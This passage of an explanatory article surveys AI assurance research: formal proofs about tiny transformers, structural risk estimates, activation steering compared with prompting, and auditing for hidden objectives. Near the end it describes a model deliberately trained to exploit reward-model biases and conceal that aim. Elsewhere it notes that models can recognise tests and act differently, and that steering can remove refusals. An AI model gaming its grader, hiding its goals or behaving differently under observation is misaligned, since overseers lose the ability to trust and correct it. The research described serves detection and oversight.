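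The programme then changed direction twice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the next phase of machine learning research shortly before the application deadline. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon exist without its help. ARIA moved the £18 million for this phase into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of work on applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

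ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives rapid progress in AI as another reason for the second change. That progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available, and a safer way of deploying AI is less useful if anyone can use such models without it. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Neither source gives the failure of world models as a reason. The programme narrowed its aims before settling whether such guarantees are feasible for physical systems.

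Cybersecurity also needs a much smaller world model. To verify a program that filters network traffic, engineers have to describe the traffic and what an attacker can do, but not the weather or the behaviour of pedestrians. HACMS, an American military research programme from the 2010s, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with a crew. However, the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes that AI will reduce that effort.

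ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. For physical systems, the public results are mostly preparatory. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA reports no measured reduction in risk from an AI system working under such a guarantee. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open how quickly its methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

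## Turning an explanation of a small transformer into a proof

A safety monitor can make a warehouse robot safe even if nobody understands the network that plans its movements. Proving something about the network itself is harder, because a verifier that has only the weights may have to split the proof into exponentially many cases. Knowing how the network computes its answers might make far fewer cases necessary. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a very small transformer that outputs the largest of K numbers. They worked out how it finds the answer, used that explanation to prove lower bounds on its accuracy, and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

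### How the network finds the largest number

In the main experiment, the input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformer has a single layer with one self-attention component and none of the ReLU neurons found in ordinary language models. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible lists.

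A network calculates a score for every possible answer c and outputs the answer with the highest score. Leaving aside the order of the list, which has little effect, the score is

score(c) = a₁C(t₁, c) + … + a_K C(t_K, c) + D(t_K, c)

where t₁, …, t_K are the numbers in the list. Each a is the share of attention that a number receives, and the shares add up to 1. C(t, c) is what the number t would add to the score of answer c if it had all the attention. D is a smaller contribution from the last number, which bypasses attention. C and D are tables with 64 rows and 64 columns, and anyone can calculate them from the trained weights.

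Attention increases with the size of the number, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step of 1, so in the list [12, 37, 40, 5] the 40 gets about 98% of the attention. The table C then copies that number to the output. In almost every row t, the highest entry is the one for the answer t, which exceeds the others by about 22 on average. The exceptions are the rows for numbers from 0 to about 6, which matter only if all four numbers in the list are that small. This happens in about one list in 7,000.

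The explanation also suggests which lists are difficult. In [39, 40, 39, 39], the 40 gets only 53% of the attention on the average figures, and the three 39s together get 47%. The answer 40 then leads by about 1.5 points, and the entries of D, typically about 2.5 in size, could reverse that lead.

### From the explanation to a theorem

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy of any network with this design, whatever its weights. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in that run. If the explanation is wrong for some network, b comes out too low but is still a valid lower bound on accuracy, so nobody has to trust the explanation.

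The simplest program tries all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A better program makes use of the formula for the score. Let m be the largest number in the list and c a wrong answer. The network prefers m to c if score(m) − score(c) is positive. Each share of attention is an exponential, e^s(t), divided by the sum of the exponentials for the whole list. Multiplying by this sum doesn't change the sign, and it leaves one term for each number:

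e^s(t₁) g(t₁) + … + e^s(t_K) g(t_K) > 0

with g(t) = C(t, m) − C(t, c) + D(t_K, m) − D(t_K, c). For a given m, c and last number, each term depends on a single number in the list. If the term for 12 is smaller than the term for 37, replacing the 37 in [12, 37, 40, 5] with another 12 makes the sum smaller. If it is larger, replacing the 12 with 37 does so. A network that is right about both [12, 12, 40, 5] and [37, 37, 40, 5] must therefore also be right about [12, 37, 40, 5].

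So the program needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose these, however long the list is. The program also assumes the least favourable order and calculates the tables only once. Gross and colleagues call the result the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than trying every list, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

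Much of this saving comes from the transformer's design, since the argument about replacing numbers works for any weights. The researchers' finding about these particular networks is that order hardly matters, so assuming the worst order reduces accuracy only slightly.

The advantage grows with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer lists or a larger vocabulary. The table covers those trained on numbers from 0 to 63, with 151 in each row. The true accuracies for K = 5 and above are estimated from samples.

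| K | Operations to try every list | Operations for the cubic proof | True accuracy | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁷ | 99.92% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁷ | 99.90% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁸ | 99.88% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁸ | 99.5% | 88.4% |

For K = 20, nobody could try every list, but the proof takes less than two minutes. Unlike a bound from testing, the proven bound doesn't depend on which lists were sampled, so it has no confidence level. The 88.4% is a share of all lists, weighted equally, so accuracy in use could be lower if users mostly entered lists of nearly equal numbers. The researchers would then have to rerun the calculation with the new distribution, which their method allows.

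### Shorter proofs that guarantee less

To take fewer steps than the cube of the vocabulary size, the program has to stop considering three numbers at a time, which means using more of the explanation. For example, numbers far below the maximum get almost no attention, so the program can treat them as one group and assume the worst about how the network copies them. It can also assume the worst value of D for each answer instead of checking every combination of largest and last number.

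The worst cases of two parts of a calculation may not be able to occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the largest number in the list. For one largest number the parts are 0 and 10, and for another they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A program that minimizes each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the average of the second part, for each largest number, into the first part. Only deviations from the average then need to be bounded separately. The example has no such deviations, so the method gives the correct minimum of 10.

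They tried 102 proof strategies in all. These are the main ones for K = 4, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% (true accuracy) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Below cubic, with averages moved | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Below cubic, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
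| Simplified attention table and D | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Attention table never calculated in full | 2 million | 31.6% |

Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so even the last figure is better than chance. But a proof of 70% accuracy falls far short of the network's actual 99.92%. The strategies in the last three rows use more of the explanation than the one that proves 70.2%, yet they don't reduce the amount of arithmetic at this size. One reason is that Gross and colleagues found no quick way to bound the copying table C, so every program still has to calculate it in full.

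The simplified attention table does provide evidence that better explanations lead to better proofs. If attention depended only on the size of each number, a single component (one value per row times one value per column) would describe the whole table. In the trained networks, the largest component is about 620 times as strong as the next. With proofs of equal length, networks with a higher ratio tended to have higher proved accuracy. When the table was simplified by the most direct method, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in proved accuracy between networks.

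### Small errors with large worst cases

The attention table is the product of several smaller matrices, and simplifying each of these before multiplying them would save more arithmetic. This introduces only a small error in each matrix. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combine in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

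An invented example shows why this gets worse with depth. Suppose that every neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and that each input has an unexplained error of about ε. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the error of the sum is again about ε. If they all push the sum in the same direction, they add up to 100 × 0.1ε = 10ε. A proof that can't rule this out has to allow for an error of 10ε after one layer, 100ε after two and 1,000,000ε after six, while the real error may still be about ε.

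In the network with two neurons, splitting the proof into cases ruled out impossible combinations. This method is impractical for thousands of small errors with no recognisable pattern. To prove that the errors cancel, the researchers would have to know why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a person could understand.

A similar proof for a large language model would need an explanation that leaves very little unexplained in each of its many layers, or a new way to prove that the unexplained parts cancel out. It would also need a definition of a correct answer for each prompt. Gross and colleagues leave open whether their approach can scale, and argue that proof is difficult because networks are hard to understand. This argument is only partly convincing, because an error that nobody can explain may be harmless in practice and still make the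 bound useless.

### Two more small tasks

The transformer in the main experiment has no ReLU neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, added a layer of 512 of them. Their network adds two numbers a and b as on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers knew what went into the ReLU layer and what came out, but not how the layer did its work. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral, with each neuron acting as one thin rectangle under a curve:

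∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, and k is one of a few frequencies that the network learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The difference between the rectangles and the area under the curve depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is, so a program can bound it without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues met their modest target of an error smaller than the quantity itself, but their result bounds only the layer's output and not the network's accuracy.

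In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of such networks, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that neither could support a useful bound on accuracy without trying every input. Their own explanation, which combines elements of both, gave a proof three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the bound too loose.

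A factor of three is a small saving, but the proofs showed which explanation accounted for more of what the networks do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, however researchers arrived at it. At present, this seems a more realistic use of the method than certifying a network that people rely on.

### Estimates that assume errors cancel

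Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has made this its main line of research. ARC derives its estimates from a network's structure rather than from samples of the network's behaviour, but they rely on unproven assumptions, such as that certain quantities are independent.

As with the car's two sensors, independence can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the catastrophe's probability at 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about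 10¹⁸ samples.

ARC conjectures that every network has a structural estimate at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, given suitable information about how the network works. This information could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, as long as an algorithm can use it.

The clearest result so far is from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their networks consist of layers of neurons like those in the collision-avoidance system, but with random weights instead of trained ones. The task is to estimate the average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution. For the first layer this is simple. If a neuron's sum z has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, then the average of ReLU(z) is

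σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

and σ follows directly from the weights. In later layers the sums are no longer exactly normal. The algorithm therefore carries forward their averages, how they vary together, and corrections for how far they depart from a normal distribution. More corrections usually make the estimate more accurate but cost more computation.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling, so depth is a problem here too. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in running time the algorithms were often slower.

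Such estimates could matter most for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would almost always have contained no such event, and the rule of three would then have given an upper limit of about one in 1,900. However, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved their accuracy results on average over random networks with somewhat simpler neurons, so the estimate for any particular network could still be wrong.

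Training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't account for. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress on networks with two layers, only one of them trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One has 10 parameters, and ARC worked out from its weights that it fails on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, but can explain only a few of its neurons. It would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as by sampling.

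The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record structure in large language models as training creates it, because that structure may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimate. ARC has only begun to work on realistic inputs, which follow no known formula, and it also needs a precise function for identifying catastrophic outputs.

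Even then, an estimate would not be a guarantee, and according to the account, such estimates can perform terribly when their assumptions are false. Researchers could compare the estimates with samples for events common enough to observe. Close agreement would be some reason to trust the estimates for rarer events, but those events might have causes that the assumptions don't cover.

### Testing the explanation or replacing the network

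Researchers can also test an explanation without deriving a bound from it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that a description of a network must meet to count as a mechanistic interpretation. The description is a program, and the axioms are meant to ensure that it captures what the network computes. One natural condition of this kind is that replacing a part of the network with the function the description assigns to it should leave the network's answers unchanged.

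The main test case is a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems, which ask whether several conditions of the form "this or that" can all be true at once. For example, "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B" cannot all be true. The researchers could not explain the transformer's second and final block from the attention patterns alone, so they used software to learn decision trees that describe what the block does.

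Testing an explanation on samples is probably the easiest method in this section to apply to a large language model, because it doesn't require a bound on worst cases. Someone would still have to describe every relevant part of the model, and the result would be only a statistical guarantee about that description.

A more radical idea is to extract a program from the network and verify the program instead. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in 2023 as a route to provably safe AI. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated the extraction for very small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) extends this work to attention.

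For the network that finds the largest number, the extracted program could be a single loop that stores the largest number so far. A verifier can easily prove this program correct for lists of any length. But the proof applies only to the program, and the network gives a wrong answer for 0.08% of lists, or about 13,000 of the 16.8 million. To transfer the guarantee, someone would have to prove that the network and the program agree, which brings back the problem of unexplained errors. The alternative is to use the program instead of the network.

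Discarding the network makes sense for sorting or arithmetic, where a short program can do the whole job. A program extracted from a large language model would have to reproduce an enormous amount of knowledge about language and the world, and it might be as hard to read as the weights. It would also need a formal specification, which nobody has for most conversations. Extraction therefore seems most promising for separate skills that can be defined precisely, such as adding numbers or checking dates. The language model could then call the verified program for those tasks.

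## Steering by prompt and steering by internal features

Proving a bound on a network's accuracy takes an almost complete explanation of the network, which nobody has for a large language model. Activation steering requires much less. If researchers find a direction in the activations that goes with a concept, they can add it while the model runs and see whether the concept appears in the text. An operator can also ask for the concept in the prompt. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches, along with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, and found that prompting worked best. Later work has narrowed the gap, and on some tests closed it.

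### Finding a direction and adding it

The simplest way to find a direction is called difference in means. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers run the model on texts about the bridge and on other texts, average the activations in one layer over each group, and subtract:

w = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Whatever the two groups have in common, such as being in English, mostly cancels out. With only three activations, the averages might be (4, 1, 7) and (1, 1, 3). The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the direction w = (0.6, 0, 0.8). To steer, the software replaces the activations h of each token in that layer with

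h + αw

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. With a strength α of 10, activations of (2, 5, 1) become (8, 5, 9).

A sparse autoencoder provides thousands of directions without labelled texts, and a language model can name them. The operator looks for a suitable name and adds its direction in the same way, or fixes the feature's strength at a chosen value. This covers many concepts at once, whereas difference in means needs examples for each new concept. Wu and colleagues, however, used only 144 examples per concept, at a total cost of less than one cent.

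### How AxBench keeps score

The test used two of Google's instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues chose two layers in each model and, for each layer, drew 500 concepts from a public list of named sparse-autoencoder features. They then gave the model ordinary instructions and steered it towards a concept while it answered. If the instruction is to suggest a recipe and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a good answer suggests a recipe, mentions the bridge and reads well.

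A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2 points for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge scores 0.

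The lowest score above zero is 1, for one point on each scale. An average of 0.165 means that between 8.25% and 16.5% of answers scored above zero.

For methods that add a direction, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions per concept, then tested the best strength on five other instructions. For prompting, they had a language model write a text telling Gemma to include the concept and placed it before the instruction.

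### Good detectors that steer badly

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a finished text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over both models and all layers tested:

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns to edit activations) | 0.741 | – |
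| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few extra weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by name | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT (main direction of differences between texts) | 0.127 | 0.712 |
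| PCA (main direction of variation) | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe (direction trained to detect) | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

A high detection score is no evidence that a feature gives control. The linear probe is one of the three best methods for detection but one of the two worst for steering. A direction can be a reliable sign of a concept without having much effect on the output. The two rows for sparse autoencoders also show that using labelled examples to choose the feature greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

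Detection was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

Prompting improved from 0.71 with the smaller model to 1.07 with the larger one, while difference in means stayed at 0.24. The larger model is presumably better at following instructions, which helps only prompting. Stronger steering didn't help either, because it always made the models worse at following the original instruction. Both models are small and now old, so the exact gap may not hold for current ones.

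### Sparse autoencoders with better labels

If features are mislabelled, an operator who looks up "baseball" may add a feature for something else. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore took their labels from the tags that users give their own questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and mostly inactive elsewhere. They also estimated how strongly each feature affects the output, dropped rare tags, and kept the 50 best matches.

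For several of the forums, sparse autoencoders with these labels steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as LoRA fine-tuning did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. In AxBench, LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model and sparse autoencoders scored less than 0.2.

Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of the automatic descriptions. But easier concepts don't explain all of it, because the gap between the two methods' scores for the concept alone almost disappeared. A bigger reservation is that Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features that best matched a tag. Their results show that some features steer well, but an operator starts from the concept she needs, which may have no good feature.

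Jørgensen and Hansen also doubt the judge, which sometimes gave no points for the concept even though the text was on the right topic. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people give some scores more generously than the judge does, but it showed no clear bias towards any method. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with features in products. They describe it as a controlled form of damage to the model and consider it useful for testing whether a feature's label is right.

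### Imitating a prompt from inside

A prompt also changes a model's activations, and researchers can measure the change. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write an answer with a steering prompt, ran the same answer through the model without that prompt, and took the difference between the activations at each token. With a prompt that asked for sycophancy, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it changes the activations at many tokens where a prompt would barely change them.

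Their replacement keeps a fixed direction z for each layer but lets the strength depend on the current activations h:

h + α·ReLU(h·u + b)·z

The ReLU sets the strength to zero wherever h·u + b is negative. Training adjusts z, u and b until the activations resemble those the prompt produces.

The version of this method that intervenes in every layer scored 0.871 on the AxBench concepts for layer 20 of the smaller model, compared with 0.731 for prompting. On the concepts for layer 20 of the larger model, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. Both gains came from answers that included the concept more often. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. When Heyman and Vandeputte compared answers of equal coherence, the method also beat prompting at giving three models a set personality.

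It did less well on instructions about format. A version trained to reproduce the prompted answers instead of the activations followed more of these instructions than prompting in only one of four models. Some of the instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single direction can't express both "two sections" and "three sections". When the instructions containing numbers were excluded, this version beat prompting in three of the four models.

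An operator can combine prompting with steering by internal features. For Phi-3-mini, prompting alone achieved 72.5% compliance with the format instructions, and adding steering at a single layer raised this to 89.8%, with a small loss of coherence.

### How long and how hard to push

A prompt comes only at the beginning, yet it affects the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether a steering vector applied only at the beginning could do the same. They added the vector at just the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting the answer to a mathematics problem.

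The short intervention often kept much of the control that steering at every token gives, and the model did better on tests of knowledge and mathematics than it did when steered at every token. The intervention even affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu can't yet tell whether the effect persists in the activations or in the words the model has already written.

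Prompting worked better than steering for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, but steering gave more control over safety and writing the answer in plain text. Models tend to put mathematical answers in a box anyway, so steering may be most useful when an instruction goes against a model's default behavior.

Each result of this kind also depends on how strong the researchers made the intervention. Two directions of equal length can have very different effects, so it isn't obvious what to hold equal in a fair comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using sentences in which a model has to choose between "is" and "are". They transferred a group of features from a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject, or the reverse, and checked whether the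 model then preferred the other verb.

Different ways of calculating the strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features lead to slightly different interventions. Zhang and colleagues compared an alternative calculation with the standard one on 304 new inputs to a Llama model. The standard intervention changed the model's preference in 175 cases. The alternative failed in 11 of these when it had the same total size as the standard one, but in none when it was adjusted to change the model's output probabilities by the same overall amount.

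A researcher who had matched only the sizes could have concluded that the two calculations differ more than they do. But matching the outputs isn't a general solution. In a small test with "himself" and "herself", matching the size separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Matching the outputs also requires running the input first, so it helps diagnose a difference but doesn't provide a setting for future inputs.

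### Internal states that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering a model almost surely leads to activations that no prompt can produce. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point of its target. They use this result to argue against treating steering as a quick way to find out what a prompt could make a model do, as researchers sometimes do.

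The idea is that prompts are separate texts that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while activations can take any value in a continuous space, so prompts produce only isolated points in that space. For the proof, let g be the squared distance between the activations of a steered prompt s and those of any candidate prompt s′. If g is zero, s′ reproduces the steered state. As a function of the network's weights, g is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights hit with probability zero. For instance, θ² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random θ from a bell curve almost surely misses both. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which g is not zero. An exact match therefore has probability zero for each pair of prompts, and because the prompts can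 be numbered, the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The network uses smooth functions such as GELU. ReLU, which has a kink at zero, doesn't qualify.
- Its weights start out random. To cover trained models, Mishra and colleagues rely on an earlier result about networks trained for a finite number of steps.
- The steering vector is random, or a difference in means from at least two examples in each group. If someone designs a vector to produce a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.
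- The numbers have unlimited precision. Real computers round them, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

Experiments on three small models were consistent with this. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token of every steered prompt. The tokens with the closest activations mostly matched the original prompt. Steering seems to have moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another prompt.

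But the theorem excludes only exact matches. It would also hold for a steering vector a billionth as long, which would hardly change any output. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt can come to a steered state.

Different states can also lead to the same text. If one state gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.85, software that picks the most probable token will write "yes" in both cases. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered requests before a request that the model normally refuses. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. In the terms of the formality experiment, prompting can reach an output even when it can't reach the steered state that leads to that output.

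Mishra and colleagues are therefore right that successful steering doesn't prove a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt, though it doesn't rule that out either. A company that offers a model only through a text interface has to test prompts separately.

This theorem is compatible with one by Zhu and Zhu, which gives conditions under which steering matches a prompt exactly. Their theorem goes in the other direction, from an added prompt token to a vector that reproduces its effect, and it concerns one attention head, a part of a layer that averages values from earlier tokens according to their weights. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 10, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 2. Together they contribute a weight of 4 and a weighted total of 16. Changing the existing token to weight 4 and value 4 contributes the same, so the prompt token is no longer needed.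 But a later token may give each of the two a weight of 2, and the value would then have to be 6. The match is therefore exact for one reading position and generally only approximate for others.

### Prompting as an experiment

If prompting controls models better than most internal methods do, it may also be a good way to study models. Holtzman and Tan argue that it is, and that researchers undervalue it because they confuse prompt engineering with prompt science. Prompt engineering looks for the wording that works best on one task, often by trial and error. Prompt science varies prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim, for example that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's results in mathematics. Researchers found that effect by prompting, and developers later built it into the training of reasoning models.

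Prompting can also suggest why a model behaves as it does. GPT-4 handled ciphers that shift the alphabet by 1, 3 or 13 letters much better than ciphers with other shifts. Those three shifts are common on the internet, which points to the training data as the cause. To find the steps of the computation, researchers have to look inside the model, as they did with the small networks that learned clock arithmetic. Holtzman and Tan compare the two approaches to behavioural psychology and neuroscience. Heyman and Vandeputte combined them by starting with prompts that worked and then measuring their effect on the activations.

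A common objection to prompts is that they are brittle, because a trivial change in wording can change the answer. Holtzman and Tan reply that the model infers a lot from little context, and that this sensitivity helps researchers find out what it responds to. This is a good answer for a scientist, but it doesn't help an operator who needs the same behaviour from every wording.

They also claim that language models are easier to study than people because observation doesn't affect them. But models can recognise many tests and may behave differently in them, so a prompting study needs controls for whether the prompt looks like an experiment, much as a study of people needs controls for the effects of being observed.

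### What carries over to new prompts

AxBench tests steering on instructions that were not used to choose the steering strength, but it uses only five per concept. Even if all five answers were good, the failure rate for that concept could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. Using 20 instructions, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, would lower this limit to 14%. The averages over hundreds of concepts are much more precise. An operator can use them to decide which method to try first, but she would still have to test it on her own concept. The averages also apply only to instructions like those in the test.

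A fixed vector can fail to transfer even to a similar task. In the format tests, Heyman and Vandeputte kept the strength at the value used in training. A constant vector in one layer, trained on successful answers, had almost no effect in three of the four models. For Phi-3-mini, compliance was 11.6% with the vector and 11.9% without steering. When the strength could vary from token to token, compliance was 62.8%.

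Moving a direction to another model is harder still, because it has meaning only within one layer of one network. Wu and colleagues learned to translate directions from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, using thousands of concepts for which they had trained directions on both. For new concepts, the translated directions scored 0.541, compared with 0.630 for directions trained on the larger model itself. A prompt needs no translation, and Holtzman and Tan point out that techniques such as step-by-step reasoning work across many large models. However, two models responded quite differently to the same prohibition in the blackmail tests.

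Steering has an advantage over prompting when users are uncooperative, because the software adds the steering vector whatever the user writes, while text in the conversation can outweigh an instruction in the system prompt. But changing the activations does not guarantee that the answer will change. Heyman and Vandeputte found that after an intervention at a single layer, the later layers partly returned the activations to what the model would normally compute.

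None of these methods gives a worst-case guarantee. Adding a constant vector in one layer amounts to changing some of the network's constants, so the steered model is another network of the same size and is just as hard to verify. An operator who steers a model by prompt or by vector therefore has to rely on statistical evidence, and has to collect it again whenever she changes the vector, its strength or the layer.

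## Looking inside a model for faults that tests miss

Unlike an operator who steers a model towards a chosen concept, an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe may not know what to look for, and the model may behave well in every test she tries. To find out whether looking inside helps, researchers train a fault into a model and ask other people to find it. Much of this work builds on an Anthropic experiment from March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of the four teams that investigated a language model in that experiment found its concealed aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

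### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often use a reward model's ratings to train a language model, which can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained in two stages to do this deliberately and to hide it. The model first read invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper, which supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

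An auditor who notices that the model has added chocolate to an omelette recipe has found only a symptom. To win, she has to find the common cause of the symptoms, which is that the model does whatever it has learned that reward models score highly.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the aim by inspecting active sparse autoencoder features, among other techniques. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. That data included the invented documents, which an auditor can find quickly by searching for "reward model". If a model had picked up a similar aim by accident, there might be no document describing it.

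### Automated auditors

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can play the game again after learning the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the task to AI agents that could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of runs and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another program pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the internal tools and the data search were key to finding the aim.

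The sparse autoencoder helped, however, only if its own training data included the invented documents. It may therefore have worked as a roundabout way of searching that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a list of activations h into a text z, and a second copy turns the text back into activations R(z). Training makes the error

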